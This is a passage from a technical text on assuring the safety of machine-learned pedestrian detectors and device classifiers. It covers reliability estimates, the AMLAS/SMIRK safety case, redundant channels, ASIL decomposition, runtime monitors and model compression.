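| Rainy night | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

The detector misses 3.8 people in 1,000, and over half of those misses happen on rainy nights, which account for only 1 encounter in 100. Halving the miss rate on rainy nights would reduce total misses by 26%, compared with 12% for halving it by day. In a city where 5% of encounters happen on rainy nights and 86% by day, the same detector would miss almost 12 people in 1,000.

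The rarest cell usually has the least data. If the developers recorded 100 encounters on rainy nights and the detector missed 20, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in that cell runs from about 13% to 29%. The total could then range from 3.1 to 4.7 in 1,000, even if every other figure in the table were exact.

### Smaller cells and the trouble with images

Dong and colleagues use much smaller cells, defined by the input values. They want every input in a cell to have the same correct label, so that they know the label of any random input they generate there. They rely on an earlier finding that, in common image collections, images of different classes lie well apart. The safe distance is usually three to seven times the size of the disturbances used in robustness studies.

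They demonstrate the method on a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two classes:

1. They find the smallest distance between points of different classes, 0.004013, and divide the square into 250 by 250 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. They estimate how often points fall in each cell by replacing every observed point with a small smooth hump and adding up the humps.
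3. They draw random points in each cell and count the errors. If a cell contains no observed data, they take the label that the classifier itself gives most often there as the correct one. If a cell contains data from both classes, they count the classifier as always wrong.
4. They multiply and add.

The estimated probability of error was 0.49%. The plain average over all cells was lower, at 0.30%, because the classifier made most of its errors near the border between the classes, where points were also most frequent. An ordinary test set gave an error estimate of 1.8%.

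The published upper confidence limit in this example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. With the published variance of 0.000004, the paper's formula would give an upper limit of about 0.88%. The published limits match the formula only if the figures labelled as variances are standard deviations. An assessor would have to ask which is correct, because the upper limit on the error rate is almost twice as high if the figures are variances.

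The method cannot cover images in the same way, because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and ten intervals per value would give $10^{196{,}608}$ cells. Dong's team therefore uses a network to compress each picture into a few numbers, from which the network can also reconstruct the picture. They estimate frequencies in this compressed form, then test small regions around a random selection of the collected images.

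They applied this version to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and tanks, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training (training on images altered by attacks) reduced the underwater robot's estimated probability of error. But it lowered the wheeled robot's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a loss can make a classifier less reliable overall even if it becomes more robust.

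The estimate depends on seven assumptions, some of which are doubtful for a pedestrian detector. One is that the collected data reflect the frequencies in actual use, but developers often deliberately collect equal numbers of each class. The treatment of cells without data is riskier. If a detector misses everyone under an open umbrella, it would label the empty cells for such people "nobody", and the method would count those misses as correct. Dong's team acknowledges that this treatment fails in regions where a classifier does very badly, and suggests having people label the inputs there. The image version avoids empty cells by testing only around collected pictures, but this leaves out anything that was not photographed.

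The underwater study also did not establish a limit to compare the estimate with. The team used a fault tree to trace how a misclassified object could bring the robot too close to the equipment it was inspecting. They proposed human divers and remote operators as the benchmark for acceptable risk, but found too few records of how often people fail at this work. The model is therefore most convincing when it uses broad conditions whose frequencies developers can measure, such as rain and darkness. When it uses image-sized cells, it can help developers compare two versions of a network, but its assumptions are too weak to support an absolute limit.

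### Time to a successful attack

An operational profile does not describe attackers, because they choose the input. Meyers and three colleagues developed a different measure, the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, which he presents in his thesis. It is based on survival analysis, which statisticians use to study how long patients live or machines run before they fail. Here the survival time is how long an attack program has to compute before it finds a change to the input that fools the classifier. Testers can also include attacks they stopped before the classifier was fooled, since it survived at least that long.

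The measure compares a model's survival time, the average time before an attack succeeds, with its training time. Suppose that training takes 10 hours and an attack succeeds after 2 seconds on average. The attacker could then fool the model 18,000 times in the time it took to train. If a defence doubles the training time and raises the survival time to 3 seconds, this number rises to 24,000. The defended model resists each attack for longer, but it needs more training time for each second of resistance.

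Meyers intends the measure for predicting failure under attack and rejecting vulnerable designs early. This use is reasonable because developers can compare many candidate networks before spending months testing one. The comparison with training time also partly answers the earlier objection that a faster computer changes the failure rate. If the same computer trains and attacks the model, doubling its speed on both tasks leaves the ratio unchanged.

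However, computing time differs from time in use. The thesis defines survival time in general as how long a system continues to function correctly, which for a car would mean hours of driving. An attacker may need a week of computing to design a sticker, but can then print it and put it on a hundred signs, where it may affect every passing car for months. If the attacker never makes the sticker, it endangers no cars, however quickly a program could design one. The measure therefore measures only the computing time needed to prepare an attack, and developers need separate evidence about whether the attack works on the road and how many people it would endanger.

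### A safety case from start to finish

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case, and it covers the whole development of a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS and adapts them to software that learns by trial and error. Borg and colleagues followed the original stages for SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake.

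| Stage | What developers produce | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something else |
| Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model | Limits on misses, false reports, position errors and processing time |
| Data | Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data | 4,928 simulated scenes with a person and 100 with a simple shape, such as a cone |
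| Learning | A trained model and internal test results | Training on three of the eight available human figures |
| Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training | 208,884 images, with three figures that were new to the detector |
| Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of its errors | 38 driving scenarios, repeated with small random changes |

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument, and developers return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. Imrie's team points out that AMLAS assumes the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. Developers therefore have to justify those requirements elsewhere in the safety case.

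SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, the detector checks the camera image for a person. A second network, the anomaly detector, then compresses and reconstructs the relevant part of the image. If the reconstruction is poor, the anomaly detector treats the object as unfamiliar and the car does not brake. This check is meant to keep the car from braking for cones and other shapes.

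Engineers from another company, who had not helped to develop the detector, carried out the verification. The results were as follows.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False reports within 80 m: at most 0.1% of images | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Series of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m: at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

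By Borg and colleagues' figures, the system fails the written requirement that 99% of image series contain no more than one miss. In the results, 2.3% of series contained more than one, and the requirement permits only 1%. They conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but their results table uses a looser limit of 3%.

The anomaly detector also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and 92% of the additional misses involved the only adult man in the verification images, a construction worker. By a rough calculation, the system missed him in about 9% of the images in which he was within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The overall rate was lower, at 3.2%, because the system did much better with the woman and the child. The team examined the results for children separately and found them acceptable, but did not do the same for the worker.

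If the anomaly detector rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores it from then on, whatever later images show. This rule makes sense for a cone, but a single wrong rejection of a person could prevent the vehicle from braking throughout its approach.

The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The verification images with people come from 1,848 simulated scenes and show only three human figures. More images of the same three would add little evidence about how the system treats people who look different. The results have no confidence intervals, and an interval calculated from the number of images would be far too narrow.

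In the final tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and did not brake for any of the 13 simple shapes. The car still hit two people. One started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and had hardly slowed down when it hit her. The detector had worked correctly, but the car had too little time to stop. SMIRK also passed the same scenarios with small random changes, bringing the total to 50 successful responses to pedestrians. Even if testers had drawn those 50 at random from actual driving, the results would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system's rate of failing to respond is below about 6%.

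The SMIRK team states that the system was never meant for real cars, but it shows how much work a safety case takes. AMLAS requires 34 separate pieces of evidence, even for one pedestrian on an empty road. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) criticises both AMLAS and the reliability model of Dong's team for relying on manual work and concentrating on the period before release.

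### What the evaluation should show

Developers should choose which disturbances to test based on the ODD. If the car will drive in rain and at night, they need to test rain, darkness and the two together, at the strengths that occur on its roads. A ready-made corruption suite may leave out glare from a wet road and include image distortions that no camera produces. A narrow ODD, such as SMIRK's clear daylight, reduces the testing needed, but only if the developers can keep the car inside it. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, but a real car could also encounter someone lying in the road after a fall.

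The limits should come from the hazards. Burton explains that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Engineers have to define who counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian the car must be able to detect, and how many successive errors it can tolerate before it acts dangerously. They can derive the tolerable number of errors from the braking distance, and the permitted miss rate from the acceptable number of injuries. SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg's team checked that the target was workable for their system, but did not derive it in the safety case from an acceptable number of injuries.

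The detector must also perform well for each relevant group of people and conditions, because an overall miss rate can hide failures in rare groups. Suppose 1 in 2,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair and the detector misses half of them. This adds only 0.25 misses per 1,000 encounters, which might fit within the overall limit even though the car would be unsafe for wheelchair users. Each group therefore needs its own limit and confidence interval, based on encounters instead of images. Developers can't test every conceivable group, since even 50 groups with 300 encounters each would require 15,000 encounters. They should use the hazard analysis to choose the groups before they see the results, or they may overlook one on which the detector does badly, as happened with the construction worker.

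The version tested has to be the one that goes into the car, including the network's weights, the threshold, the image preparation and every later stage that can suppress a detection. A test of SMIRK's detector alone would have found 165 misses within 50 metres, but the complete recognition system produced 2,927. If developers change any of these parts after the test, they have to repeat the test or show why the change cannot affect the result.

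Finally, developers need to trace the remaining errors to their effects on the whole car. Burton argues that measured failure rates will rarely be enough alone, so developers also need to know what causes the errors and whether later stages can catch them. Some of SMIRK's reports were counted as false even though they were of real children, because their boxes overlapped the correct ones by less than half. Braking for those children would have been right, so counting these reports as dangerous would overstate the risk of needless braking. The error rate can understate the risk when the system permanently rejects an unfamiliar object, because one wrong image can then matter far more than its share of the errors.

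### Deciding whether to release the pedestrian detector

In the earlier example of a car with a supervising driver, the detector could miss up to 1 in 1,000 people for whom the car had to brake. The detector in the three-cell table misses 3.8 in 1,000, so it fails. The developers could exclude rainy nights from the ODD, but the rate in the remaining conditions would still be 1.8 in 1,000. If they excluded all night driving, the rate would be exactly 1 in 1,000, which leaves no margin for uncertainty in the test.

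Release in daylight could still be unacceptable. Suppose the developers find that every daytime miss was a person under an open umbrella, and that the detector missed everyone under one. In the earlier example's rainy city, where 1 pedestrian in 50 has an open umbrella, the daytime miss rate would be 20 times higher. Knowing that the detector always fails in a common situation should be enough for the developers to stop the release.

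Suppose they retrain the network with many more umbrellas and want to release it for day and night. They could divide the overall limit as follows and then test the new version on fresh data:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Highest permitted miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 8,200 |
| Dry night | 0.09 | 0.003 | 1,370 |
| Rainy night | 0.01 | 0.02 | 205 |

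At these limits the detector would miss 0.92 people in 1,000. The test sizes are somewhat larger than the zero-failure rule gives for a single limit, because the developers want 95% confidence that all three limits hold at once. To show that the detector misses at most 1 in 100 people carrying open umbrellas, they would need another 300 encounters with such people, all without a miss.

Several other findings should stop the release even if the detector passes these tests:

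- The ODD includes snow, but nobody tested the detector in snow.
- The car brakes needlessly more often than its hazard analysis permits.
- The developers changed the threshold after the test to reduce false alarms.
- The detector missed someone at close range in another test, and nobody has found out why or shown that the car would still have braked.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 also depends on the earlier example's assumption that drivers overlook only 1 in 100 of the people the detector misses. If a study of drivers in this car finds that they overlook 1 in 5, the detector can miss at most 1 person in 20,000 without increasing the number of injuries. The tests in the table could not show that the detector meets that limit, and the developers would have to keep the car off the market until they had better evidence or another safeguard.

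## Designing the system so that a wrong classification does no harm

If a classifier misses too many people, developers can improve it or change the rest of the system so that the car still brakes when the classifier is wrong. They can add a second detection channel with a different sensor, let a conventional channel override the learned one, allow the classifier to abstain, or monitor it while the car is driving. Each of these measures adds a component that can fail, sometimes for the same reason as the classifier.

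### Redundant channels

A channel is a complete path from a sensor to a decision. In a car with two channels, a camera and a lidar each have a separate network for detecting people, and a simple program combines the results. An engineer in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) describes this as a way to set reasonable requirements for every component, because several algorithms using several sensors are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian.

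The result depends on the rule for combining the reports. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 1,000 people and falsely reports a person in 1 of 1,000 empty scenes, and that these errors are independent.

| The car brakes if | People missed, per million | False reports, per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel reports a person | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two channels reports a person | 1 | 1,999 |
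| Both of two channels report a person | 1,999 | 1 |
| At least two of three channels report a person | 3 | 3 |

With two channels, developers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A third channel reduces both but requires another sensor and network.

A system with several sensors can still have only one channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the traditional design, in which software merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of the surroundings. The sensors cover overlapping areas, but the software relies on all three, so mud on the camera lens or a metal plate that disrupts the radar can corrupt the whole model. A separate subsystem that can operate on radar and lidar alone would keep working if the lens were dirty.

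### Misses with a common cause

If two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 people independently, they both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as fog dense enough to blind both the camera and the lidar. The probability that both miss is then

$$0.05 \times 0.001 + (0.95 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.000051$$

or 51 in a million. The common cause accounts for 98% of these joint misses, so improving either channel in clear conditions would hardly help.

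| Share of misses with a common cause | People both channels miss, per million | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |
| 60% | 600 | 1.7 times |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Some faults can affect several sensors together. For example, vibration can shift the sensors relative to one another, and errors in their time stamps can make the car combine measurements from different moments. Faults can also reinforce each other, as when fog degrades the measurements of a sensor that has moved out of position. Developers could use the team's public toolkit, which has 94 routines for inserting such faults into recorded data, to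 look for conditions that defeat two channels at once.

Possenti and colleagues also note that software may compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car may then be relying on one channel without anyone knowing. If the lidar channel is not working for 1% of driving time, the two channels together miss about 11 people in a million instead of 1, even if their errors are otherwise independent. Developers therefore need both a spare channel and a way to detect when a channel has failed.

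Two networks can also share errors when every sensor is working. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs. They measured the correlation $\rho$ between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both networks always err on the same images. For two channels with the same miss rate $p$, the probability that both miss is approximately

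$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Different network layouts or starting weights made almost no further difference. At a correlation of 0.6, the second channel in the example above would reduce misses only from 1,000 to about 600 in a million.

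These networks were much less accurate than a car's detector, misclassifying about 10% of the letters and 30% of the photographs, so the exact correlations may not hold for cars. Using different sensors should reduce the correlation more. When the team simulated this by showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different side, the correlation fell further, but the channels were still not independent. A special training method removed the average correlation but made the individual networks less accurate.

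The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. In the eighth of the images with the highest combined confidence, the two networks shared almost every error, while in the lowest eighth the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. Some of the confident errors may be wrong labels in the test set. If they are real errors, they are a problem for the earlier proposal to run several pedestrian recognisers and treat disagreement as a warning, because the networks would give the same wrong answer.

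A second channel can prevent many misses, but developers cannot claim the full benefit without a large test. To show directly that a pair of channels misses at most 1 person in a million, testers need about 3 million encounters in which at least one channel detects the person. If they could assume that the channels' misses were independent, about 3,700 encounters without a miss for each channel would be enough. This apparent saving is part of redundancy's appeal, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation between the misses is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly.

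### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 normally passes the ASIL of a safety goal down to every requirement that engineers derive from it. ASIL decomposition is an exception for redundant designs. Engineers may replace one requirement with two at lower levels if each of two elements can meet the original requirement alone and the elements are sufficiently independent. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted combinations:

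| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

When a safety requirement is split between two channels, their levels add up to the original level if QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4. For a driverless taxi that must brake for people at ASIL D, engineers could develop a camera channel and a lidar channel to ASIL B each. Each channel must be able to trigger the brakes alone. If both depend on the same power supply, or both networks were trained on data that lack people in dark coats, the channels are not sufficiently independent and the reduction from D to B is not justified.

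Morikawa and Matsubara recommend that engineers look for cascading failures as well as common causes. In a cascading failure, one component's failure makes another fail, for example when a crashed camera program overloads a computer that the lidar program also uses. According to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), earlier work has shown that a vehicle can also check the independence of its subsystems while running. Such a check could reveal a shared data source but would be unlikely to reveal that two networks will overlook the same kind of pedestrian.

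Morikawa and Matsubara suggest going further and using three or more learned components. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three independent hardware faults as safe because it is so unlikely, and they believe the same reasoning might apply to three networks that are wrong at the same time. They would require the networks to use different inputs, or to have different designs, training data and development teams. The experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues are strong evidence against accepting that reasoning without measurement, since even networks with different designs and data shared most of their errors.

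### A conventional channel that can overrule the network

A channel without machine learning is less likely to share a network's errors. Suppose a car's learned system chooses its speed and path, while a separate program uses only radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If the car is about to run out of room to stop, the program applies the brakes, regardless of the network's output. It can add braking but cannot cancel the learned system's braking. Volvo's emergency braking system could have served this purpose in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

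According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the standards require the safety mechanism in this arrangement to be sufficiently independent of the learned component and to meet the full SIL or ASIL originally required for the hazard. Engineers can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, so they don't have to show that it meets an ASIL. This is the "D and QM" combination in the table.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, designed a related system for freight trains that run without staff. From the available performance data, they concluded that a learned channel alone could not reach SIL 3. They therefore use two channels that each estimate the distance to an obstacle. If both channels report an obstacle, a voter passes on the shorter distance. If they disagree for long, the voter signals a perception error.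 The researchers recommend conventional image processing for one channel, but also allow two differently trained networks. They require a statistical test of independence in either case.

That test has to be large. In the example with 5% common misses, a test of 10,000 encounters would probably contain no joint miss.

A conventional channel must also be simple enough to verify, which limits what it can recognise. Radar can detect that something is ahead but may not distinguish a person from a harmless metal object, so designers often let such a channel brake only at the last moment. The corridor-based braking monitor described earlier seldom braked needlessly at crossings, but it failed to prevent about a quarter of the avoidable collisions there.

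### Classifiers that decline to answer

A classifier can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. This turns a wrong answer into an omission, which the rest of the system can detect and respond to. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues (2024), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe five designs:

- A self-checking classifier calculates how far each answer can be trusted as part of its own work.
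- A watchdog timer rejects answers that take unusually long or short to compute.
- An input check rejects data unlike the training data.
- An output check rejects answers with low confidence scores.
- A safety wrapper combines checks before, during and after classification.

They tested input checks, output checks and wrappers on tables of measurements and on images, and included inputs of kinds that the classifiers had not met in training. These three results show how much the benefit varies:

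| Task and safeguard | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in a control system, input check | 12.57% | 0.13% | 12.5% | 99% |
| Attacks on a computer network, wrapper | 12.33% | 2.25% | 24.5% | 41% |
| Small photographs, wrapper | 40.8% | 13.9% | 52.4% | 51% |

The leak detector withheld almost exactly the answers it should have. On the photographs, the wrapper removed two thirds of the errors, but the share of images with a correct answer fell from 59% to 34%.

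An output check that rejected every answer with a confidence score below 0.8 left the leak detector's error rate unchanged at 12.57%, because the classifier gave high scores even to a type of leak missing from its training data. The input check that succeeded was a decision tree, which normally learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If its developers had examples of the unfamiliar leak, the result is weak evidence that the check would catch inputs nobody expected, which are the ones a car most needs to detect.

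An omission is useful only if the system has a safe response to it. Zoppi and colleagues point out that a car can often safely reject an uncertain reading of a traffic sign, as long as it recognises the sign in time in a later image. For a pedestrian detector, they expect omissions to trigger emergency braking. At ten images a second, a detector that withheld 12.5% of its answers would produce more than one omission a second on average, so the car could not brake for every one. It would have to wait for several in a row or slow down gently.

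Ignoring the object is also dangerous. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, caused additional misses. The system can instead pass a withheld case to a second classifier, but this takes time, and the second classifier may make the same error.

### Monitoring for broken rules

A runtime monitor can also check whether the classifier's answers make sense over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a framework called FAME that generates such monitors from written rules. Engineers express each rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. For example:

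$$G\big((d < 30 \wedge \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(c > 0.8)\big)$$

$G$ means "always" and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The rule requires that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian at a distance $d$ of less than 30 metres, its confidence $c$ must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A program translates the rule into a small monitor, which reads the detector's output during driving and raises an alarm when the output breaks the rule. Engineers decide in advance how the car should respond to an alarm.

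Yang and Wang tested a monitor for a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time, although a small connected device may still have little spare capacity for one.

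In one run, the car turned into low sun, and the detector lost a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor raised an alarm because a tracked person had disappeared without leaving the area. If the pedestrian had first stepped into view during the glare, the rule would have missed the error because there would have been no earlier detection to compare with.

In the two runs the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that a real pedestrian must never receive such a label. A simulator records which objects are pedestrians, but on the road the monitor would need a second channel for that information.

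The detection rate of 29 in 31 has a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang identified the 31 failures with the same rule that the monitor checks, so the rate measures how well the monitor applies its rule rather than how many of all dangerous errors it would catch. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. There were none in 100 runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. If a run represented a minute of driving, that would be about two false alarms an hour, far too many for a monitor that brakes hard.

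Yang and Wang argue that ASIL decomposition would allow a learned detector in an ASIL D function to rely on a simpler monitor at, for example, ASIL B. Under the permitted combinations, the detector would then also have to meet ASIL B, and someone would still have to show that a neural network does. The detector could be reduced to QM only if the monitor met ASIL D, as Morikawa and Matsubara also say. Independence is another difficulty, because this monitor reads the detector's output and cannot find a person the detector never reported.

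### Where the product can stop and where it cannot

The workshop saw can simply stop if two channels disagree, the classifier withholds an answer or a monitor raises an alarm, so a false alarm mainly wastes working time. Designers can also let the blade turn only while the sensor keeps sending an "all clear" signal, so that a broken sensor stops the saw too. Zoppi and colleagues describe similar exchanges in railway systems, where equipment that sends nothing for many cycles counts as faulty.

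According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function makes a vehicle safe, but an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a fault. At 120 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² takes almost seven seconds and 111 metres to stop. It has to steer and monitor the road throughout, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard.

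Designers can make a car respond to a failure in three ways. A fail-safe car brings itself to a controlled stop. A fail-degraded car continues within tighter limits, for example at a lower speed or only as far as the hard shoulder. A fail-operational car switches to a redundant system and continues normally. The third option is the most expensive because the backup has to be able to drive the car, and the backup gives little protection if both systems make the same mistakes.

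*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the fault response that designers claim from the one a car can achieve in a particular scene. A design may rely on pulling onto the shoulder, but a parked lorry may be blocking it, or sun glare may prevent the car from finding it. Glare is a particular problem because it may also have disabled the main system. The paper proposes recording where the car stops, how often the response succeeds under each set of conditions, and how long the car takes to detect the fault, begin its response and reach a safe condition.

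The proposal also calls for rating the response by the lower confidence limit of its success rate instead of the average. With 95% confidence, 100 successful manoeuvres in a row would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. The proposal is sensible, but it includes no measurements from real vehicles and leaves developers to set the required success rates.

### The driver as a fallback

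Many cars rely on a driver to correct the system. Shinde and colleagues note that the controllability classes in ISO 26262 depend on the driver being attentive. The delayed braking in simulator studies and the inattentive operator in Tempe, both discussed earlier, are reasons to doubt that drivers will be.

How well a driver can prevent harm depends largely on whether the car gives a warning. If a monitor detects that the camera is blinded, the car can prompt the driver to take over while it slows down. If the detector misses a pedestrian without warning, the driver has to notice the person and the car's failure to brake. A classifier that flags its doubtful answers therefore makes the driver a better safeguard, but only if the warning comes early enough. A warning two seconds before a collision is of little use to someone who needs an extra second and a half to react.

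*Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Bacciu, Carta and colleagues) points out that if a car may hand control to its driver, its safety depends partly on the driver's fitness and alertness. In the proposed design, a network estimates stress from signals such as heart rate, and the car permits a sporty driving mode only when the driver is calm and alert. The car also disables that mode in unfamiliar conditions, so an error by the network cannot switch it on there.

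Disabling an uncertain function works for a sporty mode, which the car does not need, but not for pedestrian detection, because the car must still be able to brake for pedestrians. The network that assesses the driver can also be wrong, and a low stress level is poor evidence of attention, since someone absorbed in a phone may be calm.

Before relying on drivers to catch the detector's misses, developers should therefore measure how often drivers do so in the car they are developing. A driver who overlooks 1 in 5 of the people the detector misses reduces the number of unprotected pedestrians by a factor of 5. A second channel that misses 5% of the people the first misses would reduce it by a factor of 20, and would avoid the problem of a driver's attention fading on a long journey.

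## Safety requirements for learned models in connected devices

A car's driver might notice a pedestrian that the model missed. Most connected devices, however, run unattended in homes and workshops where nobody knows how the model works, so they have to detect their own problems or fail harmlessly. A device's purpose determines whether it needs safety requirements at all.

### Which connected devices have a safety function

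These devices all have a safety function:

| Device | Harm it should prevent or reduce | Effect of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector on a machine | Contact with a moving part | The machine keeps running |
| Gas detector | Explosion or poisoning | The valve stays open and no alarm sounds |
| Fire detector | Burns and smoke inhalation | People keep sleeping |
| Fall alarm | Hours on the floor without help | Nobody comes |
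| Medical monitor | An untreated change in heartbeat or breathing | Staff receive no alert |

A fall alarm has a safety function because it shortens the wait for help, even though it cannot prevent the fall. A voice-controlled speaker or light switch normally has no safety function.

A smart lock that recognises residents' faces is harder to classify because whether it has a safety function depends on its use. Its usual purposes are convenience and keeping burglars out, and if it fails to recognise someone, that person has to use a key. It could also trap people during a fire, but designers can prevent this with an inside handle that works without power or software. If a manufacturer sells the same lock for a swimming pool gate, the lock has a safety function because keeping the gate closed protects children from drowning.

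If a separate cut-out keeps the boiler from overheating, a thermostat that learns when a household is at home serves only to improve comfort and save energy. It would have a safety function if the manufacturer relied on it, instead of a cut-out, to prevent overheating.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, makes a similar distinction. It defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or one whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose and so has some influence over the classification, but the failure test applies regardless of that purpose. A thermostat that is the only protection against cold for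 frail care home residents would probably meet that test, even if its maker advertises it as a convenience.

### How a small device differs from a car

The processor in a small device may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory, while a colour picture of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels takes up 4.3 megabytes. The device must therefore use much smaller pictures. If a picture of 96 by 96 pixels covers an area 6 metres wide, each pixel covers about 6 centimetres, and a hand is less than two pixels across. At this resolution, the device may recognise a person but not a hand beside a blade, however good its network is.

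*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes similar constraints in vehicle electronics. More accurate models use more computation and energy, and a large model may produce its output too late. Strong encryption can also overload a small processor and make it miss deadlines. A wireless machine guard has to protect its signals from tampering and still deliver them in time.

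Cheap sensors drift as they age. Suppose a gas sensor loses 5% of its sensitivity each year, and the alarm should sound when the gas reaches 10% of the concentration at which it can explode. After five years the sensor reads 77% of the true value, so the alarm does not sound until the gas reaches 13%. A neural network trained on data from new sensors may perform even worse, because ageing can change the pattern of readings as well as their size.

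Installation also varies more than in cars. A car maker mounts the camera in the same place in every car, but a carpenter may fix the sensor too high or point it at a lamp. Instructions prevent these mistakes only if the carpenter follows them. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, published in 2022 by a German institute for occupational safety, describes the usual order of preference for reducing risk: safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. It also recommends monitoring products after sale, as makers of medical devices must, because developers cannot test every situation in advance.

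The safe response to a lost connection depends on the device. With the "all clear" design described earlier, the saw stops when the signal disappears. If the sensor sends ten signals a second, 1% are lost, and the saw stops after three losses in a row, it will stop needlessly about once in 28 hours. Radio interference usually comes in bursts, so needless stops could be much more frequent. A fall alarm has no comparable safe state. It should run its model on the device, sound a local alarm when it cannot reach anyone, and warn a carer if it stays offline.

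A remote update can correct a defect in every device overnight, but it can also introduce one. Remote updates also make it harder to use the "proven in use" route to approval, which accepts a record of trouble-free operation as evidence. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the software and processor must stay exactly the same throughout that record, and IEC 61508 requires the record to cover at least a year. A device whose model changes every few months cannot meet these requirements.

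### Quantisation and pruning

Developers usually train a network on a powerful computer and then compress it to fit the device. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer binary digits, most often 8 instead of 32. A network with 250,000 weights then needs 250 kilobytes instead of 1,000. The program divides each weight $w$ by a step size $s$ and rounds to the nearest whole number:

$$q = \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right) \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

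The device stores the whole number $q$ and calculates with the approximate weight $\hat{w}$. Eight bits can represent whole numbers from −127 to 127, so if the largest weight is 0.508, the step size is $0.508/127 = 0.004$. A weight of 0.3017 is then stored as 75 steps, or 0.300. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, but one unusually large weight increases the step size for all the others. If the largest weight were 5.08, the step size would be ten times as large. Developers therefore often use separate step sizes for different parts of the network.

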